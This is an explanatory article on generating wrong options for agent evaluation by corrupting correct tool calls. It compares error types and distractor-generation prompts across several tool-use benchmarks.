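# Generating wrong options for agent tests by corrupting correct tool calls

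## How an agent can be tested by choosing between tool calls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files or running commands. The obvious way to test an agent is to give it a task, let it run and check what it achieved. Another kind of test uses fewer resources because it doesn't run the agent. The test-maker takes a record of a task that an agent or person has completed, cuts it off partway, and asks a model to choose the next step from several options, given the task and the steps so far. One option is the step that came next in the record. The others are wrong, and a second language model often writes them by introducing errors into the correct step.

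The usefulness of the test depends heavily on how the correct tool calls are corrupted. A model has to follow the task to avoid options that are wrong because of what has happened in it. But a model can avoid options that look broken without reading the task, so a high score on those is little evidence that it can follow the task.

### Calls, loops and trajectories

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing instructions for another program to carry out. A tool call is a structured instruction that contains a tool's name and values for its arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to outside tools, the tool is `get_weather` and its only argument, `location`, has the value "New York". The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

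A plain language model answers each prompt in turn. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that decides for itself when to fetch information or act on it, with the result of one tool call shaping the next. The agent harness is the software that passes these calls and their results back and forth. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

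The agent repeatedly makes a plan, takes an action and gets feedback. The recorded sequence of plans, calls and results is called a trajectory. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models not yet trained as agents, gives a short example. The task is to find the agrarian university where the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 studied.

1. The agent plans to look up the president and his education, and calls `web_search` with a query about both. The results name the winner, Badra Gunba, but no university.
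2. It plans to look into Gunba's education and calls `web_search` with the text "Badra Gunba university education". Two results have him entering Abkhazian State University in 1998, and two have him graduating from an agrarian university in Saratov in 2003.
3. It calls `task_complete`, with no arguments, because it now has the answer.

### From a trajectory to a question

Any step of this record can become a test question. The notation here follows Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*. Let $x$ be the task, $a_i$ the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ the result it returned. The history at step $t$ is everything before that step's action:

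$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The recorded action at step $t$ is the correct option, $a_t^+$. Each wrong option, or distractor, is written $a_t^-$. The model usually also gets descriptions of the available tools. The expected score from guessing among $k$ options, called the chance level, is $1/k$. Li and colleagues pair each correct action with one distractor, so the chance level is 50%. Qin and colleagues write five distractors for each step of a web-research trajectory, which lowers it to about 17%.

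Suppose a test-maker cuts the Abkhazia trajectory at $t = 2$. The model receives the task, the first search and its results. The recorded second search is the correct option. The three possible distractors below are made up for illustration, though Qin and colleagues use the same kinds of faults.

| Option | Tool call | Status at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba university education" | Correct |
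| B | `task_complete`, no arguments | Wrong: no result has named a university yet |
| C | `web_search`, text: "who won the 2025 election in Abkhazia" | Wrong: the first search settled this |
| D | `web_search`, keyword: "Badra Gunba university education" | Wrong: the tool's argument is called text, not keyword |

Qin and colleagues include both the plan and the tool call in each option of their web-research questions, reasoning that the plan largely determines which tool the agent will use and with what arguments.

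### Why test by choice

One reason is that some of the models people most want to test cannot run as agents. A base model has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions or use tools. Companies want to know early which base model is worth the expensive later training. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where a fix must pass the project's own tests. Five models solved nothing. The sixth solved 20.2%, but its fully trained version ranks only fourth among the six. Yu and colleagues suspect that it scored higher because it had seen more text in the format of agent sessions.

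Models often fail by writing something other than a usable tool call. When Yu and colleagues gave one base model a transcript ending in a header that announced a tool call, 47.9% of its continuations were prose instead of a call. More than half of those went on to invent a tool result or a user's message, as if the task were to finish the transcript. In a small trial, supplying the opening characters of the call raised the share of usable calls only from 27% to 50%.

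A multiple-choice question avoids this problem. Qin and colleagues show the base model three solved examples, then the real question, and end the prompt with an open bracket where the answer's letter belongs. A base model continues text, so it can answer by adding a single letter.

Cost is the second reason. To test an agent on software repairs, somebody has to give every task its own working copy of the repository and run the project's tests on what the agent produced. Agents also vary from run to run, so Anthropic advises several trials per task. A choice question needs its trajectory and options only once. After that, each new model has only to read and answer. (The first trajectory still has to come from somewhere, usually a much stronger model.)

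The third reason is that choosing between calls is a fairer test than writing the next call from the history and having it compared with the recorded one, which is seldom the only good call. At step 2 above, "Gunba alma mater" would have worked as well. At step 3 the agent stopped, but a more careful agent might have opened one of the pages first, since the results named two universities. Anthropic lists brittleness to valid variations like these as a weakness of graders that match text. In the choice format, the model only has to prefer the recorded action to the other options, which is fair as long as none of them would also have worked.

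### When writing the action is better

When there is little room for variation in the correct call, asking the agent to write it works better than offering options, which can give the answer away. Qin and colleagues do this for setting up a code repository, where the next step is often one terminal command such as `pip install requests`. They drop commands longer than 20 tokens (word fragments) and accept only an exact match. However, the `requests` example comes from a series of package installations whose order hardly matters, so a model that named a different missing package would unfairly lose the point.

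The results of Yu and colleagues support the restriction to short commands. They gave the APTBench questions to ten base models and compared the ranking with how the trained versions later did on SWE-bench Verified, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.842 for writing setup commands and 0.818 for choosing a setup plan. In issue-fixing trajectories, where the next command may be a file edit and the history runs to tens of thousands of tokens, it was 0.806 for choosing the next plan but only 0.232 for writing the next command. Ten models is a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise.

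An evaluation can let the model write its own tool calls and still be fair if it runs whatever the model writes. Yu and colleagues replay a successful trajectory up to the step at which the software tests first pass, remove that step, and let the base model continue for at most three steps. Any repair that passes the tests counts. This method again requires repositories and test runs, and malformed calls are again a problem.

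They also measure the probability the model assigns to the recorded action, which requires neither options nor execution. But a working edit and a failing one can differ by one character and be about equally probable. Assigning an action a high probability, picking it from a list and producing it unaided are separate abilities, and a score for one can't be treated as a measure of the others without evidence.

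### Models that act and models that judge

Two kinds of model take these tests. One is the acting model, which has to produce its own tool calls at work instead of choosing from a list. Multiple-choice questions therefore test its real job only indirectly, and the two results can differ widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base solved none of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when Yu and colleagues ran it as an agent, but it picked the working edit 59% of the time on four-option questions built from the same benchmark, where chance is 25%.

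A reward model, by contrast, scores or compares candidate actions, either to train an agent or to steer it while it runs. In the searches Li and colleagues consider, an agent proposes several next steps and the reward model selects which to pursue. Choosing between tool calls in a test is therefore much like what the model does in use.

This changes what makes a good distractor. A reward model is used to compare calls that real agents propose, so a distractor that no agent would write trains or tests a skill the model does not need. Li and colleagues therefore take their rejected actions from models' own attempts. Resemblance to real agents' calls matters less directly for an acting model. There, the distractor tests whether the model understands what the situation calls for, and an artificial error can do that if recognizing it requires understanding the situation.

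### Distractor calls and distractor tools

In this field, "distractor" can also mean an irrelevant tool in the list offered to the agent. *ToolMATH* (2026) gives a model the tools a problem requires along with 5, 10, 20 or 50 that it does not, drawn at five levels of similarity to the required ones. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) sorts irrelevant tools by the kind of confusion they cause. Some only sound relevant, while others accept the same kind of arguments as the right tool but have a different effect.

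A distractor call is a wrong answer, unlike a distractor tool, which is part of the situation the model is given. The model can ignore a distractor tool and write any call. A distractor call often names the right tool, as options C and D do above.

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), which deals with agents that perceive and move, has the model pick one of four tools. The wrong tools have descriptions similar to that of the right one. The procedure excludes any wrong candidate that could run in the current state and would also achieve the task, so that only one option is correct. A test that uses distractor calls also needs exactly one correct option.

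*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes a category of "premature" tools that is also useful for distractor calls. An example is `update_event` before the agent has learned the event's identifier. This tool may be the right one two steps later, whereas a payments tool is out of place at every step of a calendar task.

### Reasoning about the situation, or matching surfaces

The difference between the premature tool and the payments tool leads to the distinction on which the worth of these tests depends. **A question measures reasoning about the situation to the extent that the right choice depends on the history. It measures surface matching to the extent that a model can make the choice from the options alone.**

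We can check this with options A to D by keeping the four calls the same and moving the cut to $t = 3$. The history then includes the page naming the university in Saratov, so the correct option becomes B, which is to stop, and A needlessly repeats an earlier call. A model given only the options gets the same input for both questions. If it picks A with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, its expected number of correct answers across the two questions is $p + q$, which is at most 1. A model has to use the history to average more than that.

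Option D uses "keyword" where the other searches use "text", so a model can rule it out without knowing the task. That alone raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. If all the wrong options were like D, the question would mostly test whether a model can spot malformed calls.

The usual check is a choices-only test, in which the model sees only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) considers three ways to succeed at one: memorising the question, exploiting patterns in the options (such as a favourite word, or one odd number among even ones), and guessing the missing question, which is a more legitimate strategy than it sounds. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that all twelve models tested scored well above chance without the question, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on grade-school science.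 Some of this success was shallow. One model picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because only the engine did not belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer succeeded. Often, though, the models' written reasoning included an attempt to reconstruct the question. On the science set, the reconstructed questions matched the originals 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

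The same thing can happen with tool calls. Option A contains Gunba's name, so a careful reader of the four options may infer that the agent already knows who won, and rule out option C. This is fairly good reasoning, but it doesn't draw on the history, which the reader has never seen. The definition therefore applies to the question and doesn't measure how well the model reasons. A model that could have answered from the options alone may still have used the history when it was given.

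A question that depends on the history may still take little reasoning to answer. "Badra Gunba" appears in the results of the first search and, among the options, only in A and D. A model could eliminate B and C by keeping only options that repeat a person's name from the latest result, then reject D for its odd argument. It would reach the right answer without working out what the agent was trying to find out.

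## Choosing which errors to introduce into the correct call

A test-maker who corrupts a correct call must first decide what should be wrong with it. APTBench, built by Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes its choices in unusual detail. It includes 1,031 questions about the next step of a web-research agent, 614 in English and 417 in Chinese. Qin and colleagues took hard factual questions from an existing set and used agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to research the answers. They kept a trajectory only if its answer matched the reference and a human checker could derive that answer from what the agent had found, which excluded runs where the model relied on memory. They turned every step of the remaining trajectories into a question.

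The agent has three tools. `web_search` and `task_complete` appeared in the Abkhazia trajectory, and `browse_website` takes a page's address and a question about the page. The errors that make sense depend on which tool the agent should use next. For example, stopping is an error only while the task is unfinished. Qin and colleagues therefore use a separate list of errors for each kind of step.

| Error | Correct step: search | Correct step: open a page | Correct step: stop |
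|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant page | Open a page that doesn't help | Open an unrelated page | Keep opening pages |
| Moving on too early | Search for the next subtask while the current one is unsolved | Search for the next subtask without reading the page | – |
| Stopping too early | End the task | End the task | – |
| Needless search | Search again for what the last result settled | Repeat an earlier search | Repeat the last search or start a new one |
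| Mismatched argument | State the right plan but search for something else | State the right plan but give an address or question that doesn't fit it | – |
| Malformed call | State the right plan but misuse the tool | State the right plan but misuse the tool | State the right plan but misuse the tool |

On search and browse steps, the language model that writes the five distractors can choose from six types and may use one of them twice, so one question might contain two malformed calls and another none. On final steps, it has only three types for all five distractors. An average over such questions mixes quite different tests, so the type of every distractor is worth recording.

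### One item worked through

The second step of the Abkhazia trajectory, where the correct option is to search for Badra Gunba's education, can illustrate each type. The first search returned five results, which also show that Gunba won 54.73% of the vote and the loser, Adgur Ardzinba, won about 42%. The distractors below are invented to fit the types. A real item would have five distractors.

| Option | Plan | Call |
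|---|---|---|
| Correct | Search for Badra Gunba's educational background or university | `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba university education" |
| Irrelevant page | Read about the election's effect on relations with Russia | `browse_website`, url: the result about Abkhazian-Russian relations, question: "How will relations change?" |
| Moving on too early | Check that the president's university is an agrarian one | `web_search`, text: "is Abkhazian State University an agrarian university" |
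| Stopping too early | End the task | `task_complete`, no arguments |
| Needless search | Find out who won the presidential election | `web_search`, text: "Abkhazia presidential election 2025 winner" |
| Mismatched argument | Search for Badra Gunba's educational background | `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba share of the vote" |
| Malformed call | Search for Badra Gunba's educational background | `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba university education", max_results: 10 |

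Two of these distractors took some care. One of the five search results is a "who's who" of the election, which would be a bad page for a distractor to open because a profile of the candidates may well say where they studied. The page about relations with Russia is a safer choice. Moving on too early is an awkward error to introduce at this step because Gunba's education is the last thing the agent needs to find out. With no next subtask to jump to, the distractor has to check an answer that the agent doesn't have yet. Requiring one distractor of every type at every step would produce many forced examples like this.

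### What the solver has to read

The solver (the model taking the test) can reject some of these options with much less reading than others. In APTBench, the prompt includes the specification of each tool, with its arguments and their types, so the solver can see that `web_search` accepts only `text`. Many search tools have a setting like `max_results`, but this one doesn't. To reject the malformed call, the solver needs only the specification and the call. A short program that checks calls against specifications could also reject it, and would pass the other six options.

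The format checker would miss the mismatched argument, but the solver can still reject the option without the history by noticing that its plan mentions education while its search text is about votes.

The other errors can be described with notation from *ToolChoiceConfusion*, which uses it to decide which tools an agent should see. Let $s_t$ be the set of facts the agent knows at step $t$, and $g$ the set of facts it needs to finish the task. An action requires facts $R$ and should produce facts $E$. In this notation, the errors are as follows.

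| Error | What makes the option wrong |
|---|---|
| Stopping too early | $g \not\subseteq s_t$: the agent lacks something the task asks for |
| Needless search | $E \subseteq s_t$: the agent already knows what the search would find |
| Moving on too early | $R \not\subseteq s_t$: the action relies on something the agent hasn't found out |
| Irrelevant page | Nothing in $E$ helps the agent reach $g$ |
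| Mismatched argument | The call does not carry out the stated plan |
| Malformed call | The call breaks the tool's specification |

Stopping too early, searching needlessly and moving on too early are all errors because of $s_t$, and the solver can only learn $s_t$ from the history. These are the distractors that test reasoning about the situation. An irrelevant page is wrong because of $g$, so reading the task is often enough to reject it. **For mismatched and malformed calls, neither the task nor the history matters.**

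A quick way to apply this without the notation is to check whether the option would be correct at some other step. Looking up the winner would have been a sensible start at step 1, but `max_results` is an invalid argument for this tool whatever the history.

That also explains why malformed calls are tempting. A distractor must be wrong, and a call that is wrong under every history is certain to be wrong under this one, but that also makes it uninformative. Errors that depend on the history are riskier, because the test-maker has to read the history carefully to be sure they are errors. For example, a second search for the same fact is reasonable if the first one failed. Stopping too early is the best compromise of the six, since it is usually easy to confirm that the answer hasn't been found yet. But there is only one way to call `task_complete` correctly, so this error can supply only one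 distractor per item.

The mix of error types affects how informative a score is. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small base model, chose correctly on 53.1% of the English questions, about three times the chance level. We can't tell from the overall score whether it followed the research to some extent or ruled out broken options and guessed among the rest.

### Making a mismatched argument depend on the history

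The name of an error type doesn't fully determine what the solver must read. If the option about Gunba's share of the vote had no plan attached, its call would be coherent, and the solver would have to notice that the first search had already returned the figure. Qin and colleagues have good reason to include plans, but including them turns a needless search into a visible contradiction.

It is also possible to keep the plan and choose a better wrong value:

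- **Plan:** Search for the new president's educational background
- **Call:** `web_search`, text: "Adgur Ardzinba university education"

Ardzinba lost. Nothing in the option contradicts anything else in it, and its wording closely follows the correct call. It also defeats the shortcut of keeping only options that repeat a name from the latest results, since both candidates appear there. The solver has to find out who won. (A model that remembers the election from its training could still reject this option without reading the results, a weakness of any trajectory about public facts.)

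A useful instruction for mismatched arguments is to replace the correct value with another value of the same kind from the history. In a file-editing task, that could be the path of a different file the agent has opened. In a booking task, it could be the identifier of a flight the user turned down.

### Choosing the wrong tool

An assistant that handles email, files and a calendar has many more ways to pick the wrong tool than a research agent with three tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* sorts the wrong tools in its 100-tool collection into five classes, which a test writer can turn into distractor calls.

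Its running example is a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent knows the date, the description and the new time, but not the event's identifier. It should call `search_events` to get the identifier, then `update_event`. At the first step, the classes might give these distractors, again made up for illustration:

- **Premature:** `update_event` with the identifier "evt_482" and the new time. The call is valid in form, but no result has supplied that identifier.
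- **Relevant but wrong:** `create_event` with the dentist's appointment at 4 PM. This would run, but it would leave the old appointment in the calendar.
- **Risky:** `delete_event` with an invented identifier. Risk alone doesn't make a call wrong, so this one works only because the user didn't ask for a deletion.
- **Near-duplicate:** a call to a tool whose name and description closely resemble those of `search_events`. The collection contains such a pair for email, `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`.
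- **Cross-domain:** a call to a payments or analytics tool.

The premature call is the strongest test of whether the solver follows the history. A format checker would pass it, and someone who saw only the options couldn't tell whether "evt_482" was real. The solver can reject the new appointment by reading the user's request carefully, without using the history. The near-duplicate tests attention to the tools' descriptions, and it is a fair distractor only if those descriptions distinguish the two tools. The cross-domain call tests almost nothing, because the solver can reject it by its topic alone.

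*ToolMenuBench*, by the same researchers, adds a sixth class, whose tools accept the right tool's arguments. This makes distractors easy to write, because changing only the tool's name still gives a valid call.

There is some evidence that tools that could run immediately make good distractors. In one condition of *ToolChoiceConfusion*, models saw only the tools whose requirements the agent had already met, 5.73 on average. They made 1.98 wrong calls per task, compared with 1.25 when they saw all 100 tools. But this difference may partly be because the full list gave models clues about what to look for first, such as the identifier that `update_event` requires.

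The separate results for each class in *ToolMenuBench* don't show which kind of wrong tool is hardest to reject. Success ranges from 84.4% with premature tools to 90.6% with near-duplicates, but those figures are for the best filtering method, which hides nearly everything except the next correct tool. In the main benchmark, it left an average of 0.99 tools visible, so the models had hardly any distractors to reject.

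### Errors from the tool's documentation

Test writers can also derive errors from a tool's documentation. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a general checklist of eight faults: a wrong tool name, a missing required argument, an argument of the wrong type, an empty value, a redundant argument, output in the wrong format, extra text around the call, and the wrong number of calls. A language model then writes a second checklist for each tool, without needing to run it. For each fault, this checklist contains a sample request, a call with the fault, an error message and an explanation of how to correct the call.

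A format checker could reject most of the eight errors in the checklist. The main exceptions are the wrong number of calls and a redundant argument, which the checklist defines as a real argument that the user's request gave no reason to fill in. To catch those, the solver has to read the request. None of the eight inherently involves what happened at an earlier step.

One of their corrupted calls differs from the correct one by a single added argument. A user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list, and the correct answer calls one tool for each. In the corrupted version, the area tool also receives the argument `n` with the value 4. The mistake looks natural because `n` belongs to the other tool, but comparing the call with the specification is enough to find it.

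Cui and colleagues use the corrupted calls for training, as examples of what not to produce, and here the tool-specific checklists clearly help. They measured how well models filled in tool names and arguments with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the Seal-Tools dataset, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 37.34 without this training, 68.99 after training on errors from the general checklist, and 89.75 when the tool-specific checklists were used as well.

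The best argument for keeping some malformed calls in a test is that models do make these mistakes. When Cui and colleagues counted the errors of Llama 3 8B on another dataset, most were faulty arguments and formats. A test-maker who wants to know whether a model understands tool specifications can reasonably use such distractors, ideally in separate questions with a separate score. They don't belong in a question meant to test whether the model has followed twenty steps of research.

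Writing a checklist for each tool could also produce errors that depend on the history. The checklist would need to record what an agent must know before it uses the tool and what it no longer needs to look up afterwards. Before using `update_event`, for example, the agent must know the event's identifier. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-made set of error types may miss faults nobody anticipated, and the same is true of a checklist for tests.

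### Corrupting a whole plan

Some APTBench questions ask for an entire plan instead of the next step. In 437 of them, the solver sees a code repository's directory structure and import statements and picks the right setup instructions. The correct option comes from the repository's README file. A language model corrupts that option by putting a step before one it depends on, leaving out an essential step, or adding a harmful one.

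Spotting errors in plans requires different knowledge from spotting errors in single calls. If a plan installs packages into an environment before creating it, a solver with some programming experience can reject the plan without looking at the repository. A harmful step may be just as obvious. An omitted step can be a better test, because whether the step is essential can depend on what the repository contains. But the complete plan is also among the options, so the solver might just notice that one plan has a step the others lack.

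Qin and colleagues corrupt outlines of research reports by fixed rules, without a language model. Each outline has main sections with smaller questions under them. Two distractors swap a pair of sections and also scramble the questions within a section. Two more exchange questions between sections, one deletes questions, and one adds irrelevant ones. The scramble is paired with a swap because questions within a section often have no necessary order, so scrambling them alone might produce an outline as good as the original. Swapping whole sections is more likely to make the outline worse, for instance by discussing the effects of printing money before explaining what printing money means.

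Both kinds of question test whether a model can recognize a sensible plan at the start of a task. They can't test whether the model would change the plan in response to a result, because there is no trajectory yet.

The questions about fixing software issues use the agent's own plans as options instead of corrupting a correct call. The correct option is its plan at the current step, and the wrong ones are its plans from later steps of the same trajectory. Every distractor was therefore appropriate at some point. In one example, the agent should now rerun the script that reproduces the bug, and one distractor is to fix a particular method. To reject it, the solver has to notice that the agent has just made a change and hasn't tested it yet.

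The drawback is that a step that comes later in the record isn't necessarily wrong now. Another distractor in the same example is to look for other tests that the change might affect, which a careful programmer could do before or after rerunning the script. Someone has to check that each later step depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

The best base model scored 60.9% on these questions, compared with 86.6% on the English questions with corrupted research steps and 90.2% on the corrupted setup plans. Genuine later steps may make harder distractors, but prompt length could also explain the lower score. The issue-fixing prompts are 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long, compared with 4,000 to 16,000 for the research steps, and Qin and colleagues found that some models handled that length poorly.

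### Offering other kinds of behavior

With all the errors so far, the solver chooses between particular actions or plans. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) instead offers a choice between four kinds of behavior: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for more information, and saying that the available tools can't fulfill the request.

The test starts with requests that people wrote for an existing benchmark, each with a known correct call. When the request is unchanged, the tested model should call the tool. For a second version, a language model rewrites the request to leave out a required detail, and the tested model should ask for it. The third version is a new request on a related subject that the tool can't handle, so the tested model should decline. The finished test has 1,295 questions where the model should call a tool, 1,062 where it should ask and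 1,295 where it should decline.

In this design, calling the tool is correct in about a third of the questions and wrong in the rest, so a model can't do well by always choosing it. The direct answer, however, is always wrong, because Ross and colleagues selected requests that need a tool. A model that discovered this would effectively have three options.

The results are also easy to interpret, because each wrong option matches a particular kind of mistake. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always called the tool when that was correct, but it also called the tool in 1,009 of the 1,062 questions where a required detail was missing, and in 1,030 of the 1,295 where no tool could help. Qwen 2.5 7B asked for the missing detail in 634 of the 1,062 questions. When no tool could help, however, it declined in only 78 of the 1,295 questions and asked the user a question in 645. Both models are now old, but a single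 accuracy figure would have hidden these differences.

Kinds of behavior don't always divide clearly into right and wrong. For example, one user requests a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and the generated direct answer, that the trees will grow a moderate amount, is vague but not entirely wrong. Some options that decline a request also ask the user for more information, so they belong to two categories.

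A model may also decide correctly whether to call a tool, ask or decline, and then fail to follow up successfully. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) tested ways of steering a model by altering its internal activations, including on this decision. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than a written instruction for decisions (42.0% against 40.5%), but lower for following up successfully (16.25% against 24.5%).

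The obvious remedy is to combine the two approaches, with some questions about whether to call a tool and others about which call to make. Ross and colleagues did something similar in training. When they fine-tuned a model only to imitate the correct behaviors, it became too reluctant to use tools, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of tool calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. They then trained on pairs of better and worse responses. In half of the pairs, the worse response was another kind of behavior. In the other half, it was a corrupted call, with a required argument missing, a wrong value, or one of several calls left out. The score recovered to 62.5%, although the corrupted calls may not explain the whole gain, since the training method had changed too.

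## Instructing a language model to write the wrong calls

A language model asked only for five wrong next steps will probably write some that would have worked and others whose wording makes them read like mistakes. Most instructions in a good degradation prompt are meant to prevent one of these two failures. Qin and colleagues published their prompts in full, one for each kind of correct step: searching, opening a page and stopping.

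### What the generator needs to know

The generator (the model that writes the distractors) receives the question, its final answer, the trajectory so far, the correct next action and the list of tools. It returns all five distractors in one reply.

The generator is given the final answer so that it can assess the agent's progress. One error on the list is starting the next subtask before the current one is solved. To write this error, the generator has to determine whether the last result solved the current subtask, and the search prompt suggests using the final answer to check. In the Abkhazia example, the final answer is an agrarian university in Saratov, so the generator can check the first search's results and see that they don't contain it.

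The generator has to imitate the correct action without reproducing it. Qin and colleagues warn it that other actions may also be correct, such as the same search in different words. Without this warning, the generator could easily write a rewording such as "Gunba alma mater" as a distractor, and a solver that chose it would unfairly lose the point.

The warning is easy to confuse with one of the listed errors, a needless search, which the prompt describes as a search similar to the current one with slightly different terms. Rewording the last search is a mistake if that search succeeded, whereas rewording the next search gives another correct option. An example of each would make the difference clearer, but the prompt has an example only of the rewording to avoid.

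The stopping prompt has no such warning and forbids only the correct action, presumably because nothing else seemed reasonable once the agent had its answer. But in the Abkhazia trajectory, the results named two universities, so opening a page to check would also have been reasonable, and "continue browsing" is the first error on the prompt's list. The prompt also describes the next action as browsing, apparently a leftover from the page-opening prompt. This probably did little harm, because the generator also sees the real next action.

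### Keeping the error out of the wording

A language model asked to write wrong options may label them as wrong, and a solver could then find the correct option by elimination. Qin and colleagues therefore tell the model to write only what the agent would do next. It should name a document instead of writing "browsing irrelevant documents", and write "ending the task" instead of "ending the task prematurely". They also ban phrases such as "imprecise keywords" and "insufficient information".

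Some of the suggested wording may create new giveaways. The generator is told to write "continue adjusting search terms" instead of mentioning repetitive ones. Both search plans in the Abkhazia trajectory include what the agent is looking for, so this vaguer phrase could become typical of distractors. Plans to stop could also give the answer away. The agent's plan for its last step includes a reason for terminating, "as the query is answered", while the distractors at earlier steps include only the fact that the task ends. A solver could learn to trust stops that come with a reason. The simplest remedy is to write the plans for all the options, including the correct one, in the same pattern.

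The remaining instructions require every distractor to follow the format of the correct action, so that its layout doesn't make it stand out. The model must reply with a list that a Python program can read, which keeps any item from being left out of the test. Even malformed calls must meet these requirements, so they may have a wrong argument name but not a missing bracket. A mismatched argument must still relate to the question, which rules out absurd searches.

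None of the three prompts controls length. Qin and colleagues do control it in another part of the benchmark, where the solver picks the best of several research reports. They require the generator to keep each degraded report as long as the original, adding other content if the flaw shortens it. They could easily have included the same instruction for tool calls.

### Asking for an explanation

Qin and colleagues use a different prompt for corrupted setup plans, which has the generator play a "Chaos Engineer". The generator receives only the correct plan and writes two or three wrong versions for each of three errors: a broken dependency, an omitted step and a harmful addition. It must renumber the steps, since a jump from step 3 to step 5 would reveal the omission.

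Before each wrong plan, the generator writes the name of the error and what it changed. These notes let a checker compare the intended error with the actual one, and a program can remove them before the test. The tool-call prompts leave no room for notes, so someone has to work out the type of each distractor later. The report prompts also require an explanation first. This order is sensible because a model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation can guide the corruption only if it comes first. An explanation written afterwards may just justify the change already made.

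The weakness of the Chaos Engineer prompt is that the generator has no access to the repository, so it has to guess whether a step is essential or whether two steps could safely be swapped. Missing context would be a bigger problem for tool calls, because a generator without the history can't write errors that depend on it.

### Three other designs

Li and colleagues assign the error type and let the generator choose where to put it. The generator reads a complete, correct conversation and picks one step where a model would be likely to make that mistake. It returns the correct action, the corrupted one and a short explanation of why the error is plausible. Letting the generator choose the step avoids forced examples, such as an error of moving on too early at a step where no subtask remains. But the generator may keep choosing the same convenient kinds of step, and the method doesn't suit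 a test that needs a question for every step.

They used this prompt to make training data for reward models, while the wrong actions in their benchmark came from models' own attempts. On questions drawn from the tool-use benchmark GTA, both reward models trained on this data improved by more than 22% in relative terms. But on questions from ToolTalk, another tool-use benchmark, one got slightly worse and the other barely improved. Li and colleagues conclude that realistic and varied artificial errors are still hard to write. However, the experiment measured how useful the errors were for training, and errors that help little in training might still make fair test questions.

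*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) studies how well signals inside a model reveal whether a step is correct when an earlier step was wrong. The study needs believable errors to place in the history, not to offer as options, but its prompt for "tool misuse" would suit either purpose. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, receives the conversation up to and including the chosen turn. It must make a subtle change to either the arguments or the choice of tool, one that a careless assistant might make. It returns only the changed turn, with the same fields as the original. The prompt contains no warning against changes that leave the call acceptable, and asking for subtlety makes such changes more likely.

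Their prompt for a misread result may be more useful for tests. The generator receives the last tool result separately and rewrites the assistant's next turn as if the assistant had misunderstood that result, for example by swapping two items or taking the wrong value. It could produce the search for the losing candidate's education when applied to the first Abkhazia search, and that call is wrong only because of the history. Another of their prompts produces a turn that relies on outdated information, an error that also depends on the history.

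Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, limit how much the generator may change. In their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, reward models choose between two whole trajectories. In some pairs, the worse trajectory is a small edit of a very good one. Each edit introduces one intended fault, such as ignoring a constraint the user has updated, and keeps the style close to the original. Wang and colleagues discard an edit if it changes the user's request, unintentionally contradicts a tool result, or leaves a difference in length or format that would make the comparison trivial.

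These edits change only the assistant's text, not its tool calls. That restriction makes sense for whole trajectories, because a changed call would still be followed by the original call's result. In a next-step question, no result follows the options, so the same method can change the call itself, for example by replacing only one value.

The table compares the prompts that turn a correct action or plan directly into a wrong one. It includes the prompt of Cui and colleagues, who make corrupted calls from their error checklists.

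| Design | What the generator sees | Who chooses the error | Wrong versions per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, tool calls | Question, final answer, trajectory so far, correct action | Generator, from a list | 5 |
| Qin and colleagues, setup plans | Correct plan | Test-maker, who asks for all three errors | 6 to 9 |
| Li and colleagues | Whole correct conversation, tools | Test-maker; the generator chooses the step | 1 |
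| Kim and colleagues | Conversation up to the turn, or all of it for outdated information; correct turn | Random draw from the types that fit the turn | 1 |
| Cui and colleagues | Request, checklist, correct call | Generator, from the checklist | 1 |

### Rules or a language model

A program can also corrupt calls by fixed rules. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) do this to train models to recover from failed calls. They define four errors: making a later call too soon, repeating a call, skipping a call, and corrupting the arguments. It seems a solver would need the history to recognize the first three.

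The published procedures are cruder than these names suggest. For a call made too soon, the program takes the last tool in the conversation and calls it at the start with no arguments. For a skipped call, it deletes one call and empties the arguments of the next. For a repeated call, it puts two copies of the same call in one list. A solver could reject most of these calls without knowing what had happened before, so they would make poor distractors. They are acceptable for the purpose of Su and colleagues, because their model sees an error message and has to repair the call, so the call should fail visibly.

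Their worked examples show the kinds of errors better rules could produce. In one, an agent must look up the services of four banks. It looks up bank B001 twice instead of moving on to B002. The second call is valid and is wrong only because it repeats the first. In another, an agent planning a business trip arranges transport to the hotel before booking the hotel. A program could make distractors like these by copying an earlier or later call from the trajectory, including its arguments. Someone would still have to confirm that the copied call is wrong at the current step.

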